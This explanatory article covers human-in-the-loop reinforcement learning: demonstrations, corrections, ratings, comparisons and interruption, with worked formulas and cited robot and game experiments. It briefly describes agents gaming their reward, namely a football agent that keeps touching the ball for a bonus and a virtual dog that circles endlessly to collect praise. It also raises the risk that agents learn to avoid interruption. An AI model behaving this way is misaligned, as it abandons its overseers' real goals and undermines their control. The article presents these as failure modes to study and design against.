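# Human-in-the-loop reinforcement learning: combining demonstrations, feedback and interruption, and how the combinations fail

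## The learning loop and the ways a person can enter it

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which an agent, such as a game-playing program or the software that drives a robot, learns by trial and error to collect as much reward as it can. In human-in-the-loop reinforcement learning, a person can show the agent how to do a task, judge what it did, take over the controls, or stop it. Engineers have taught robot arms to assemble computer parts this way. OpenAI used a similar method for ChatGPT. It fitted a function to people's judgements of answers, then trained the chatbot to score well on that function.

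Human-in-the-loop reinforcement learning usually means that a person supplies information while the agent is learning. Retzlaff, Das and colleagues (2024), in *Human-in-the-Loop Reinforcement Learning*, argue that the term covers all reinforcement learning, because somebody always has to define the problem, the available actions and the reward. That is true, but it makes the term too broad to be very useful.

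### One task, from state to advantage

In *Precise and Dexterous Robotic Manipulation via Human-in-the-Loop Reinforcement Learning*, Luo, Xu and colleagues (2024) taught a real robot arm to push a USB plug into a socket on a computer's circuit board, and to fit memory (RAM) cards and other parts.

At each moment the agent receives a state, a description of the current situation. For the arm, this consists of small camera images and readings such as the position and speed of its hand. Strictly, the images are only an observation, since a camera misses important details such as how firmly the gripper holds the plug, but much of the theory ignores this difference. The agent responds with an action, here a small movement of the hand or a command to the gripper. The world changes, and the agent receives a reward, a single number. Luo and colleagues gave 1 when the task was complete and 0 otherwise,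 apart from a small penalty for working the gripper. The state, action, reward and next state make up one transition, and the run of transitions from the start of an attempt to its end is an episode.

The agent's aim is a large return. The return is the sum of the rewards still to come, with later rewards counting for less:

G = r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + …

The discount factor γ, a number between 0 and 1, reduces the value of later rewards. The survey *Reinforcement Learning* (2024) gives an example with γ = 0.99, where a reward of 1 is worth 0.99¹⁵ = 0.86 now if it is 15 steps away and 0.84 if it is 17 steps away. A policy therefore earns more by finishing sooner, even when the reward contains no term for speed. Luo and colleagues attribute their arm's speed to this effect. It picked up and inserted the USB plug in 6.7 seconds, compared with 13.4 seconds for a policy that imitated a comparable amount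 of human data.

A policy is the rule by which the agent chooses an action in each state, usually by giving each action a probability. The action value Q(s, a) is the return to expect from taking action a in state s and following the policy from then on. The plain value V(s) is the expected return when the policy chooses that first action too. Their difference is the advantage:

A(s, a) = Q(s, a) − V(s)

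*What Matters In On-Policy Reinforcement Learning?* (2020) describes the advantage as a measure of whether an action is better or worse than the policy's average action in a given state.

Suppose, for example, that the plug hangs just above the socket and slightly to the left, and that γ is 0.9. If the arm shifts right, then lowers, then presses, the reward of 1 comes with the third action, so Q(shift) = 0.9² = 0.81. If it pushes straight down, the plug catches on the rim and the arm must slide it into line before lowering and pressing. The reward then comes one action later, so Q(push) = 0.9³ = 0.73. If the policy chooses between the two moves with equal probability and makes no mistakes afterwards, V is 0.77, so shifting has an advantage of +0.04 and pushing has one of −0.04. Learning means making actions with a positive advantage more likely, but a learner working from noisy estimates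 could easily miss a difference this small.

### Learning from actions that somebody else chose

The agent starts out ignorant of all these values and has to estimate them from transitions. Q-learning, a classic method, nudges its estimate towards a target built from one transition:

Q(s, a) ← Q(s, a) + η [r + γ maxₐ′ Q(s′, a′) − Q(s, a)]

Here s′ is the next state, a′ ranges over the actions possible there, and η sets how far each update moves the estimate toward the target. Suppose the current estimate for shifting right is 0.20 and η is 0.5. The arm shifts, receives no reward, and is now lined up with the socket. The best action from there has a value of 0.9, so the target is 0 + 0.9 × 0.9 = 0.81, and the estimate rises from 0.20 to about 0.51.

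That calculation doesn't depend on who shifted the plug, so the update would be the same if a person had done it with a joystick. Learning the value of one policy from data that another produced is called off-policy learning. *Reinforcement Learning* explicitly includes human demonstrations among the data that off-policy methods can use.

An on-policy method needs actions from the agent's own current policy. The simplest such method plays out many episodes and averages their returns. If a person who always shifts right held the joystick in those episodes, the average would be 0.81, which is the value of the person's policy, instead of the coin-tossing agent's 0.77. Whether a human action can serve directly as training data therefore depends on the kind of learner.

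Off-policy learners usually keep a replay buffer, a store of past transitions that they reuse for learning. *Advances in Experience Replay* (2018) describes how such a buffer, together with a separate copy of the network for computing the targets, allowed large neural networks to approximate Q. The benefit is even clearer for a robot, because each new transition takes real time to collect. Luo and colleagues keep two buffers. One starts with 20 to 30 demonstrations, and the other stores experience from practice. Each training step draws equally from both. When a person takes over, the correction goes into both buffers, while the agent's own steps before and after go only into the practice buffer. At around ten seconds each, the demonstrations amount to about five minutes of human control, but together with any corrections they still supply half of every training batch after an hour of practice.

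This freedom has a drawback. According to *Reinforcement Learning*, Q-learning may diverge when a neural network or another approximation replaces an exact table, whereas methods that adjust the policy directly provably converge to at least a local optimum for many common kinds of policy. With any algorithm, the learner also has to extrapolate the results of actions nobody tried, because each transition shows only what one action led to.

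### Why the agent needs a person at all

In *Mapping out the Space of Human Feedback for Reinforcement Learning*, Metz, Lindner and colleagues (2024) argue that in many real problems, defining a valid reward is as hard as solving the problem, and that a true reward may not exist for matters of taste. Retzlaff and colleagues think the case for human involvement is strongest when a reward is difficult or impossible to define.

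Plugging in a plug is only partly an exception, because somebody still has to turn "it's in" into a number that a computer can work out from camera images. Luo and colleagues steered the arm by hand for about five minutes to collect about 200 examples of success and 1,000 of failure, then trained a classifier on them. The classifier was generally more than 95% accurate on test data, and they added examples where it gave false positives or false negatives. Near misses matter here, since *PAKT* (2026), which uses the same RAM task, reports that half-inserted cards are common and counts an attempt as a success only when the card is fully in.

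Even a correct reward may come too rarely to learn from. If an insertion took ten exact moves with six directions to choose from each time, random motion would succeed about once in 60 million attempts. (Real tasks have more than one route to success, so the true odds are better.) One remedy is reward shaping, which rewards the agent for apparent progress. This can backfire. *Reinforcement Learning* gives the example of a football-playing agent that earns a bonus for touching the ball and learns to touch it repeatedly instead of trying to win. A bonus equal to γΦ(s′) − Φ(s), where Φ scores how promising a state is, leaves the best policy unchanged. But a person still has to invent Φ, and Luo and colleagues found shaping slow to design, specific to each task and sometimes infeasible.

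Trial and error can also break things. Slightly too much force tilts a RAM card in the gripper, and a clumsy insertion can damage the contact pins of a solid-state drive. A low-level controller can limit the force, as it did on Luo and colleagues' robots, but it cannot determine what the arm should try next.

### Five signals and what they cost

The table sets out the main ways a person can help. Its timings come from Luo and colleagues' assembly tasks.

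| Signal | What the person must be able to do | When it arrives | What the learner finds out about the task | Cost in time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Demonstration | Do the task, often through the robot's controls | Usually before practice begins | One way to succeed, action by action, in the states the person passed through | About 10 seconds each for 20 to 30 demonstrations, plus resetting the scene |
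| Rating | Recognise good and bad behaviour | During or after the behaviour | How good that one piece of behaviour was | Watching it, plus one verdict |
| Comparison | Tell which of two pieces of behaviour is better | After the agent has produced both, usually on request | Their order, but not the size of the gap or whether either is any good | Watching both, plus one choice |
| Takeover | Notice trouble and steer out of it | In mid-task, when the person sees the need | Where the policy goes wrong and what to do there | Supervision throughout training, 1 to 2.5 hours for most tasks, with less and less steering |
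| Block or interruption | Spot an unacceptable action in time, or reach the stop control | A block comes before the action happens; an interruption can come at any moment | From a block, that this action is wrong in this state; from an interruption, ideally nothing | Constant watching, unless a classifier learns to do the blocking |

Blocks and interruptions both override the agent, but they have different purposes. A block is meant to teach the agent not to take a particular action. An operator may interrupt a robot arm only because someone has walked into the room. In that case, designers want safe interruptibility, meaning that the interruption does not teach the agent to seek or avoid being interrupted.

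Metz and colleagues also distinguish between feedback that a person volunteers and feedback that the system requests, a distinction the table does not show. It affects how to interpret silence. A supervisor who could take over at any step but doesn't may be satisfied with what the arm is doing, or may have looked away. Cui, Koppol and colleagues, in *Understanding the Relationship between Interactions and Outcomes in Human-in-the-Loop Machine Learning*, report that treating silence as approval can speed up learning, but they expect the meaning of silence to vary from one domain to the next.

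*Interactive Groupwise Comparison for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) treats comparisons as more efficient than demonstrations. *Improving Policy Learning from Delayed Interventions* (2026) gives some support for this, observing that demonstrations are hard to get where a robot is awkward to operate or experts are scarce, but the claim is weaker as a general ranking. A choice between two clips carries at most one bit of information, while a ten-second demonstration pairs a state with an action at every step. Cui and colleagues point out that the field has no common measure of how much teaching demands of a person. Minutes leave out effort, and people's own reports of mental load vary enormously.

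The better argument for using several signals is that they fail in different places. *Deep Reinforcement Learning for High Precision Assembly Tasks* (2017) studies the insertion of a peg with ten micrometres of clearance. People can hardly do this themselves, so it is difficult to demonstrate, but anyone can see whether the peg went in. Comparisons, by contrast, are little help when the agent never gets near the socket, because both clips in each pair are useless. Cui and colleagues note that a teacher who must rank two equally bad grasps cannot express what a good one looks like. Demonstrations cover only the states that the demonstrator visited, and a policy that copies them drifts into others. Takeovers supply data in those other states because people step in when the learner gets into trouble, but *OHP-RL* (2026) warns that corrections can themselves be poor. Blocking an action protects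 the card but doesn't show the learner how to get it into the slot.

Luo and colleagues tested part of this directly. On the RAM task, their learner succeeded in 0% of trials with no human data, 48% with 200 demonstrations and no takeovers, and 100% with takeovers and at most a few dozen demonstrations. On assembling a car dashboard, the corresponding rates were 0%, 0% and 100%. These results strongly support combining signals, but the comparison does not hold human effort fixed, since takeovers need a supervisor throughout training. Takeovers were also unnecessary on a third task, flipping an object in a pan, where the learner reached 100% with demonstrations and no takeovers.

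### In sequence or in one estimate

There are two basic ways to combine signals. In sequential combination, each signal has its own stage, and the output of one stage becomes the starting point or the standard of evaluation for the next. Luo and colleagues first train a classifier on labelled examples of success and failure, then fill the buffer with demonstrations, and finally let the learner practise with human takeovers. Their method is still sequential even though demonstrations and corrections share a buffer, because both only help the learner find the reward, which the classifier has already defined.

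Joint combination treats every signal as evidence about a single unknown, the reward the person has in mind. Metz and colleagues describe a well-known scheme of this kind by Jeon and colleagues, which represents each signal as a choice from a set of options. A person giving a demonstration chooses one course of action from all possible ones, and a person making a comparison chooses one of two. The learner then calculates how probable each choice would be under each candidate reward.

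Suppose the arm's owner cares about either speed or gentleness, and the learner starts with even odds. The owner demonstrates a slow insertion, which is twice as likely if they care about gentleness than if they care about speed. Later the owner prefers the softer of two attempts, which is four times as likely if they care about gentleness. If the two choices are conditionally independent given the reward, the odds multiply to 8 to 1 in favor of gentleness, a probability of about 89%, regardless of the order in which the learner sees the choices.

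In a sequential system the order matters. The arm would first copy the slow insertion and then adjust to the comparison. How much its behavior changed would depend on how tightly the engineer tied it to the reference policy, which is the policy from the earlier stage. This approach is cruder, but each stage can use a standard algorithm, and nobody has to specify how likely a slow demonstration is. The joint method needs that number and does worse if it is wrong. If the owner was slow only because the joystick was awkward, for example, the factor of two is spurious and the 89% is too high.

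## Learning from demonstrations

The simplest way to use a demonstration is to copy it. Behaviour cloning treats each moment of a recording as a question with a known answer: in this state, which action did the person take? The learner fits a policy to those answers by supervised learning, the same procedure that teaches a program to label photographs, and it needs neither a reward nor any practice. If the policy π gives each action a probability, the usual loss is

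L(π) = −Σ log π(a | s)

summed over every demonstrated pair of state s and action a. Suppose the person moved the plug to the right. If the policy gives that move a probability of 0.9, the pair adds 0.11 to the loss, and if it gives 0.1, the pair adds 2.30. Training therefore makes whatever the person did more probable. Celemin, Pérez-Dattari and colleagues (2022), in *Interactive Imitation Learning in Robotics*, call this direct imitation, since the learner goes straight from recordings to a policy without working out what the person wanted.

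### How small errors grow

Supervised learning normally assumes that the test cases resemble the training cases. A cloned policy breaks that assumption as soon as it acts, because its actions affect which states come next. Suppose it errs 1% of the time in states the person visited, and an episode lasts 100 steps. If its first mistake takes it somewhere no demonstration covers, and it acts wrongly from then on, the chance that it acts wrongly at step t is 1 − 0.99ᵗ. The expected number of wrong actions over the episode is then about 37. If the policy is instead back on course one step after each mistake, the expected number is 100 × 0.01 = 1.

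Length makes things worse. With an error rate of 0.1% and no recovery, the policy takes about 5 bad steps in an episode of 100 and about 19 in an episode of 200, so doubling the length nearly quadruples the damage. Ross and Bagnell proved a general bound of this kind, which Ross, Gordon and Bagnell (2010), in *A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning*, restate:

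J(π) ≤ J(π*) + T²ε

J is the total cost of an episode of T steps, where each step costs between 0 and 1. The expert's policy is π*, and ε is the learner's error rate in the states that the expert visits. In the example, T²ε is 100, which is enough to cover every step going wrong and is much higher than 37. But the cost does grow with the square of T on some tasks, so the bound can't be improved in general.

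A different bound holds if ε stands for the error rate in the states that the learner itself reaches:

J(π) ≤ J(π*) + uTε

Here u is the most that one wrong action can add to the cost if the expert takes over afterwards. If the expert can recover within a few steps, u is small and the penalty grows only in proportion to T. If a mistake is irreversible, u can be as large as T, and the second bound is no better than the first.

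### Labels on the learner's own states

To benefit from the second bound, the learner needs to know the right action in the states its own mistakes lead to. DAgger, short for dataset aggregation, collects these actions from the expert. The expert first performs the task, and the learner is trained to imitate the recording. Then the learner performs the task, and the expert labels each state it reached with the action they would have taken. The learner is retrained on all the data collected so far, and the cycle repeats. The expert can also control some of the steps in early rounds, so that a poor first policy doesn't fill the dataset with states that a better one would never reach.

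Ross and colleagues compared cloning with DAgger in Super Tux Kart, a racing game, using a track that floats in space. The learner steered from a tiny image of the screen, and a human expert supplied the correct steering. Cloning did not improve with more laps of demonstration, because the laps were much alike and taught the learner little about recovering. After 15 rounds of DAgger, with about 1,000 labelled images per round, the kart never fell off the track. In Super Mario Bros., the expert was a planning program that always jumped well before an obstacle. The cloned Mario often got stuck against obstacles because no demonstration started from that position. The DAgger learner got stuck too, but the expert supplied the correct actions for those positions, and it learned to get out.

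The method requires an expert who stays available throughout training and can name the right action while not in control. Takeover-based variants get these labels by letting the expert take control.

### When plain cloning is enough

Foster, Block and Misra (2024), in *Is Behavior Cloning All You Need?*, show that the horizon penalty, the extra cost of long episodes, is less general than it looks. For an expert who always takes the same action in the same state, cloning from n demonstrations with the logarithmic loss above satisfies, with probability at least 1 − δ,

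J(π*) − J(π) ≤ 8R log(2|Π|/δ) / n

J now stands for total reward instead of cost, R for the largest total reward possible in an episode, and |Π| for the number of policies the learner chooses among. The episode length does not appear in the formula. If the only reward is 1 for inserting a plug, a longer task needs no more demonstrations than a shorter one. If every step can earn up to 1, R equals the episode length, and the number of demonstrations needed grows in proportion to that length instead of its square.

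This is compatible with the 37 bad steps, because the older analysis took the error per step as given. At an error rate of 1% per step, 63% of 100-step episodes contain at least one departure from the expert. Foster and colleagues bound the chance of any departure in a whole episode, and their bound halves when the number of demonstrations doubles, however long the episodes are. The error per step can fall as episodes lengthen because a longer recording holds more examples of the same rule.

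The result requires that the learner use the same parameters at every step, which is nearly universal in practice, and that its set of possible policies include the expert's. The second condition is much harder to meet when the expert is a person. In Foster and colleagues' experiments, the experts were neural networks and the imitators had the same architecture, which guaranteed that the second condition held. The performance gap between imitator and expert stayed roughly flat as episodes grew longer in a walking simulation and an Atari game, but it widened with length in a task of closing brackets in the right order, where longer sequences needed a more complex expert.

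The kart and Mario learners were far from meeting this condition. Both were linear, and the Mario expert could see internal game state hidden from the learner. DAgger's successes therefore do not contradict the theory. They suggest that interactive labels are most useful when the learner cannot fully reproduce the expert. Foster and colleagues expect interaction to help in practice, depending on the problem.

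### Inferring the reward instead

Inverse reinforcement learning tries to recover the reward that the demonstrator was pursuing. In outline, the learner proposes a reward, finds a policy that does well under it, and compares that policy's behaviour with the recordings. It then adjusts the reward until the demonstrations score at least as well as the alternatives. Celemin and colleagues call this indirect imitation, because the learner still has to turn the reward into a policy by reinforcement learning. The extra work can help when the situation changes, because an arm that has learned a reward for getting the plug into the socket can search for a new route, while a cloned arm has only learned to copy the demonstrated movements.

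Many rewards fit the same demonstrations. A reward of zero everywhere makes all behaviour equally good, so it fits any demonstration. Multiplying a reward by ten leaves the best policy unchanged, as does adding the shaping bonus γΦ(s′) − Φ(s).

Other ambiguities matter more. Suppose the socket stood in the same place in all 20 demonstrations. A reward for a plugged-in plug and a reward for bringing the hand to that point in space would explain the recordings equally well, and 200 more demonstrations like these would not distinguish them. Moving the socket would distinguish them, because an arm with the second reward would go back to the old position. Without such variety, the method has to choose between the rewards using an assumption, for example about how reliably people choose the better option, and a wrong assumption can produce a wrong reward.

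### Demonstrations inside a reinforcement learner

If a usable reward already exists, the learner can start from demonstrations and then improve by practising. Hester, Vecerik and colleagues (2017), in *Deep Q-learning from Demonstrations*, do this with an algorithm called DQfD, which adds imitation to Q-learning. Its loss has four terms:

J(Q) = J_DQ + λ₁J_n + λ₂J_E + λ₃J_L2

J_DQ is the squared gap between Q(s, a) and the usual one-step target. To compute the target, one network picks the best next action and an older copy estimates that action's value, which reduces overestimation. J_n does the same with a target that adds up ten steps of actual reward before using an estimate, so a reward late in a demonstration affects the value estimates of earlier states sooner. J_L2 penalises large network weights to limit overfitting. Its coefficient λ₃ is 0.00001, while λ₁ and λ₂ are both 1.

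The imitation is in J_E, the large-margin loss:

J_E = maxₐ [Q(s, a) + l(a_E, a)] − Q(s, a_E)

The demonstrator's action is a_E, and the margin l is 0 for that action and 0.8 for every other. Suppose the demonstrated action has an estimated value of 0.5 and two alternatives have 0.6 and 0.1. Adding the margin gives 0.5, 1.4 and 0.9, so the loss is 1.4 − 0.5 = 0.9. The loss is zero only when the demonstrated action's estimated value is at least 0.8 higher than that of every alternative.

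Q-learning from demonstrations needs the margin loss J_E because the network's values for actions that nobody tried are close to arbitrary, yet the Q-learning target takes the highest value and passes it back to earlier states. The margin loss keeps the values of untried actions below the value of the demonstrated action. J_E alone would not be enough, because it does not make the values of successive states consistent with each other, and later practice would have no sound estimates to build on.

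DQfD trains on the demonstrations for 750,000 updates before it starts playing. It then keeps them permanently in the replay buffer, and samples transitions more often if they have large errors or come from demonstrations. The supervised loss J_E applies only to the demonstrations. Hester and colleagues tested the method on 42 Atari games, with three to twelve human play-throughs of each. DQfD outscored a similar learner without demonstrations over the first million steps in 41 of the games, and the other learner took 83 million steps on average to catch up. Only filling the buffer with demonstrations at the start did worse than DQfD in both games where they compared the two. *Reward learning from human preferences and demonstrations in Atari* (2018) later used DQfD to train an agent that also learned from comparisons.

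*Efficient Online Reinforcement Learning with Offline Data* (Ball, Smith and colleagues, 2023) leaves out both the imitation term and the preliminary training. Its method, RLPD, draws half of every batch from old data and half from the agent's own practice. With 500 demonstrated transitions and 50,000 practised ones, demonstrations would make up about 1% of each batch under uniform sampling. RLPD raises their share to 50%, so it samples each demonstrated transition 100 times as often as each practised one.

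RLPD treats a demonstration only as a record of what led to what, and the reward determines whether the demonstrator chose well. Poor data is therefore usable, but RLPD lacks the margin that held down the values of untried actions, and Ball and colleagues found that these values could grow without limit. To prevent this, they used layer normalisation, which rescales the signals inside the network so that |Q(s, a)| can never exceed ‖w‖, the size of the final layer's weights. Estimates for untried actions can still be wrong, but only within this bound. RLPD also makes many updates per step of practice and averages over a large set of Q-networks. It beat earlier methods by a factor of up to 2.5 on standard benchmarks. *SERL* (2024), a software package for training robots, uses it, and Luo and colleagues' half-and-half batches follow the same scheme.

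*Active Advantage-Aligned Online Reinforcement Learning with Offline Data* (2025) criticises the random draw for ignoring how useful each transition is. Half a batch may show the arm moving through empty space when the learner is struggling at the rim of the socket. The criticism is fair, and DQfD's priorities were an earlier attempt to address the same problem, but RLPD's fixed split has the advantage of needing no tuning.

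### The demonstrator's limits

A learner trained only to copy demonstrations gets no signal that a better action exists. DAgger has the same limitation, because its labels also come from the expert. In Hester and colleagues' tests, pure imitation scored below the demonstrator in all 42 games, while DQfD, which also learned from the game's score, beat the best human play-through in 14. A reward makes it possible to outperform the demonstrator but evidently doesn't guarantee it. DQfD's margin may even hinder improvement, because it keeps favouring the demonstrated action after practice has turned up a better one.

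People also do the same thing in different ways. Suppose half the demonstrators steer 30 degrees left around an obstacle and half steer 30 degrees right. A policy that outputs one angle and minimises squared error will output zero and drive straight into the obstacle, because the average squared error is 900 at zero and 1,800 at either side. A policy that outputs probabilities can represent both routes, though it might still steer left at one moment and right at the next. Foster and colleagues show that, in general, halving the gap between the learner's performance and the expert's takes about four times as many demonstrations if the expert varies, compared with twice as many if the expert never does.

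A learner can also fail by learning the wrong cue. *Causal Confusion in Imitation Learning* (de Haan, Jayaraman and Levine, 2019) describes a learner that sees both the road and the dashboard, where a light comes on whenever the driver brakes. In the recordings, the light predicts braking almost perfectly, so the learner learns to brake when the light is on. On the road, the light stays off until the learner brakes, so the learner doesn't brake. The same network drives well when it is trained with the dashboard covered.

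The cue can be less obvious, such as the driver's previous action. *Fighting Copycat Agents in Behavioral Cloning from Observation Histories* (2020) studies learners that infer this action from several past observations and repeat it. If a driver's action matches the previous one at 95% of steps, repeating it is 95% accurate on the recordings, but a car that starts at rest will never pull away. de Haan and colleagues cite a driving experiment by Wang and colleagues in which a policy that also saw the car's recent path did better on held-out demonstrations than one that did not. On the road, however, it covered about half the distance and averaged 6.5 collisions against 3.4, although the collision counts varied widely.

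More recordings of the same kind won't help much, because the false cue holds in all of them. de Haan and colleagues train one network that can work with any subset of its inputs, which gives 1,024 candidate subsets for ten inputs. To find the right subset, they either run the network with different subsets and compare the rewards, or ask the expert about states where the subsets lead to different actions. They report needing orders of magnitude fewer expert answers than DAgger. *Initial State Interventions for Deconfounded Imitation Learning* (Pfrommer, Bai and colleagues, 2023) avoids both rewards and expert questions by varying the starting state to find inputs that can safely be hidden, but it applies this method to only two simple control systems.

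### How many demonstrations, and how good

A low error on held-out recordings is therefore weak evidence that a policy works, even for large pretrained models. In *VLA Adaptation with Real and Simulated Data*, Kripner and Straka (2026) trained a vision-language-action model, which turns camera images and a written instruction into movements, to carry a chess king between two named squares. In simulation it succeeded in about 10% of trials after training on 100 demonstrations, 32% after 1,000 and 60% after 10,000. With 100 demonstrations, the loss on held-out recordings was lowest at a point in training when the policy never succeeded, then more than doubled as the success rate rose to 10%.

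Their results on quality are less direct, since they trained only on successful demonstrations. However, they deliberately made the simulated demonstrator misjudge a reach and then correct itself, because a planner that repeats identical movements gives an imitator too little variation. This seems sensible given the Mario results, though they did not test the flawless planner. On a real arm with 128 human demonstrations, a model that had first trained on the simulated ones succeeded in 18 of 25 trials, compared with 2 of 25 for a model that had not.

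Kripner and Straka also added the policy's own attempts to the training data, in some versions with labels for good and bad behaviour. The policy responded to the labels, succeeding in 30% of trials when prompted for good behaviour and 24% when prompted for bad. But no version beat plain cloning by more than the evaluation noise. The experiment covered one task with one training run per setting, so it does not rule out a benefit from grading demonstrations elsewhere.

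## Learning from ratings and comparisons

In the simplest form of teaching by judgement, a trainer watches the agent and presses one key for good behaviour and another for bad. *Interactively Shaping Agents via Human Reinforcement* (Knox and Stone, 2009) introduced TAMER, a framework that learns from these ratings alone.

### Predicting the rating

TAMER fits a function Ĥ(s, a) that predicts the trainer's rating of action a in state s. It then takes the action with the highest prediction:

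a = argmaxₐ Ĥ(s, a)

If the prediction for a move is 0.2 and the trainer gives it 1, the error is 0.8, and the update moves the prediction part of the way toward 1. When the trainer presses nothing, TAMER makes no update, because silence is ambiguous. The learner looks only for the action with the best rating, without adding up future ratings, because Knox and Stone reason that an attentive trainer considers an action's consequences before rating it.

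Ratings arrive late, which matters when the agent acts quickly. In Mountain Car, where a simulated car rocks back and forth to climb out of a valley, a new action starts about every 0.15 seconds. Knox and Stone assume that a person takes 0.2 to 0.6 seconds to react, with every delay in that range equally likely. TAMER therefore divides each rating among recent actions according to how likely each one was to have prompted it. If a key press comes just as an action ends, that action gets no credit, the one before it gets 25%, and the two before that get 37.5% each.

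Human ratings gave TAMER agents a quick start but did not produce expert play. Nine people trained agents to play Tetris, and by the third game the agents cleared about 66 lines per game. Programs that learned from the game's own score were far behind at that stage, but after thousands of games two of them cleared more than 300,000 lines per game. In Mountain Car, TAMER agents trained by 19 people were ahead of a well-tuned reinforcement learner for about five episodes and then roughly level with it.

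### Circling for praise

Treating the ratings as reward in an ordinary reinforcement learner would be simpler, but it causes problems because the learner adds them up. Suppose a trainer wants a virtual dog to follow a path to a house and stay out of the garden. The dog earns +0.5 for each of three steps along the path and +1 for entering the house, which ends the episode. But from the last tile before the door, it can also turn back through the garden, receive two ratings of −0.5, and earn +0.5 for stepping back onto the path where it started. That loop takes six steps and earns 4 × 0.5 − 2 × 0.5 = +1.

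With a discount factor γ of 0.99, going straight into the house returns about 2.5, while circling forever returns about 17. At γ = 0.9, going in is narrowly better, at 2.08 against 2.04. A learner like TAMER, which in effect sets γ to 0, goes in when it reaches the door, because +1 is greater than −0.5.

Ho, Littman and colleagues (2015), in *Teaching with Rewards and Punishments*, found that people do rate this way. They asked 39 people to rate a virtual dog's separate moves on a scale from −1 to +1. The ratings around a six-step loop through a garden added up to +1.20 on average, and 36 of the 39 people gave a positive total. When 37 people trained a single dog over eight sessions, the loop still averaged +0.67, although only 24 of them gave a positive total. Ho and colleagues conclude that people use praise to tell a learner that an action was correct, and don't expect the learner to collect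 praise for its own sake.

Knox and Stone (2014), in *Framing Reinforcement Learning from Human Reward*, examined how a learner is affected by trainers' tendency to praise more than they punish. In two earlier studies, 45 of 46 trainers had given more praise than punishment, including some whose Tetris agents hardly cleared a line. Knox and Stone used the rating model of each of the 19 Mountain Car trainers as a reward function. With a discount factor (γ) of 1, all 19 produced the worst possible performance, and at γ = 0.99, 18 did. Those trainers had rated a short-sighted learner, so their ratings might have suited it unusually well. But success also fell as γ rose in a second experiment, in which seven to ten people trained agents live at each of five discount factors.

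One remedy is to send the agent back to the start when it reaches the goal and let it keep collecting ratings. The dog can then earn about 2.5 every four steps by going home, compared with 1 every six steps by circling. With this change, people successfully trained an agent at γ = 0.99. But the problem came back when the learner mostly updated its estimates for states near its current position, as many practical algorithms do.

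### Ratings relative to the current policy

TAMER also assumes that an action in a given state deserves roughly the same rating throughout training. *Interactive Learning from Policy-Dependent Human Feedback* (MacGlashan, Ho and colleagues, 2017) tested this with another virtual dog. Each participant watched it behave badly, passably or well for two episodes. In the third, it always took the passable route, a detour that avoided the forbidden cells. On average, people rated the first step of that route positively if it improved on the dog's earlier behaviour and negatively otherwise. On a scale from −50 to 50, the average rating was +9.8 after bad behaviour, −18.3 after passable behaviour and −10.8 after good behaviour.

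This pattern resembles the advantage, which measures how much better an action is than the policy's average. Suppose three actions have values of 10, 6 and 2. If the policy nearly always picks the worst, the middle action has an advantage of about +4. Once the policy has learned to pick the best, the advantage of the middle action is about −4. COACH, the algorithm that MacGlashan and colleagues propose, therefore treats each rating f as an estimate of the advantage and uses it to adjust the policy's parameters θ directly:

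θ ← θ + α f ∇ log π(a | s)

The gradient ∇ log π(a | s) is the direction that makes the rated action more probable, and α sets the size of the step. Praise always makes the action more likely under this update, but it can make the action less likely under TAMER. Suppose a burst of rapid praise for staying still has raised TAMER's prediction for that action to 5, while its prediction for moving forward is 4. A single later +1 for staying still pulls that action's prediction towards 1, and if it falls to 3, the robot moves forward. MacGlashan and colleagues consistently produced this kind of unlearning on a TurtleBot, a real wheeled robot.

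The robot chose an action every 33 milliseconds. To allow for reaction time, COACH matched each rating to the action taken six steps, or about 0.2 seconds, earlier. It also kept a fading record of older actions, called an eligibility trace, so that one rating could affect many of them. For ordinary ratings, an action's weight in this trace halved in about half a second. For a +4 rating, halving took almost four minutes. Training sessions lasted under two minutes, so one +4 key press reinforced nearly everything the robot had done.

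COACH learned all five behaviours in the test, including going back and forth between a ball and a cylinder. TAMER learned three and failed the two that the trainer built up from simpler parts. This is encouraging but weak evidence, because the only trainer was one of the paper's authors and knew how COACH worked. The theory also needed correcting. Shah, Halpern and colleagues (2021) found in *Convergence of a Human-in-the-Loop Policy-Gradient Algorithm With Eligibility Trace* that COACH can behave sub-optimally even when the ratings are advantages, and proved that a modified, episodic version converges.

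Trainers also don't all rate the way COACH assumes. In the first experiment by Ho and colleagues, 17 of the 39 people mostly praised correct moves, but another 17 praised the dog for being on the path even when it walked away from the house.

### From comparisons to a reward model

Live ratings require somebody to watch for as long as the agent learns. That is manageable for two minutes with a TurtleBot, but learning an Atari game takes thousands of hours of play, as Christiano, Leike and colleagues (2017) point out in *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences*. They used a modest number of comparisons to train a reward model, and the agent then learned from the rewards the model predicted.

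Three processes run at the same time. The agent acts, and reinforcement learning adjusts its policy to raise the reward that a reward model predicts. The system shows a person pairs of clips of the agent's behaviour, each one or two seconds long. The person picks the better clip, calls them equal, or declines to compare them, in which case the system discards the pair. Supervised learning fits the reward model to all the answers so far.

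To connect rewards with choices, Christiano and colleagues use the Bradley-Terry model. If R₁ and R₂ are the total predicted rewards of the two clips, the probability that the person prefers the first is

P(1 ≻ 2) = exp(R₁) / (exp(R₁) + exp(R₂))

For predicted totals of 2 and 1, this probability is 7.39 / (7.39 + 2.72), or 73%. Only the difference between the totals matters, so 102 and 101 also give 73%. A more general version multiplies both totals by a rationality parameter β, which represents how reliably the person is assumed to choose. At β = 0 each option has a 50% probability, and at β = 3 the 73% rises to 95%. Christiano and colleagues in effect set β to 1, which does little harm when comparisons are the only signal, because training can scale the rewards up or down to compensate.

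Training minimises the cross-entropy loss:

loss = −Σ [μ₁ log P(1 ≻ 2) + μ₂ log P(2 ≻ 1)]

The pair (μ₁, μ₂) is (1, 0) if the person chose the first clip, (0, 1) if they chose the second, and (0.5, 0.5) for a tie. In the example, the loss is 0.31 if the person agrees with the model, 1.31 if they disagree and 0.81 if they call it a tie. Training moves the two totals further apart if the person chose the first clip, and closer together if they called it a tie. To allow for mistakes, Christiano and colleagues also assumed that people answer at random 10% of the time, which lowers the 73% to 71% and keeps any prediction from exceeding 95%.

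The person judges whole clips, but the model computes a clip's total reward by adding up a reward for each step. Any standard reinforcement learning algorithm can then use those per-step rewards.

### What the first large experiments found

Christiano and colleagues tested the method on tasks with a known reward, which they hid from the agent and used only to measure its performance. On eight simulated robot tasks, an agent trained with 700 human comparisons performed close to one trained on the true reward. On seven Atari games, an agent trained with 5,500 comparisons learned substantially on most and matched or beat ordinary reinforcement learning on some. Each comparison took a person three to five seconds, so each task required between half an hour and five hours of human time.

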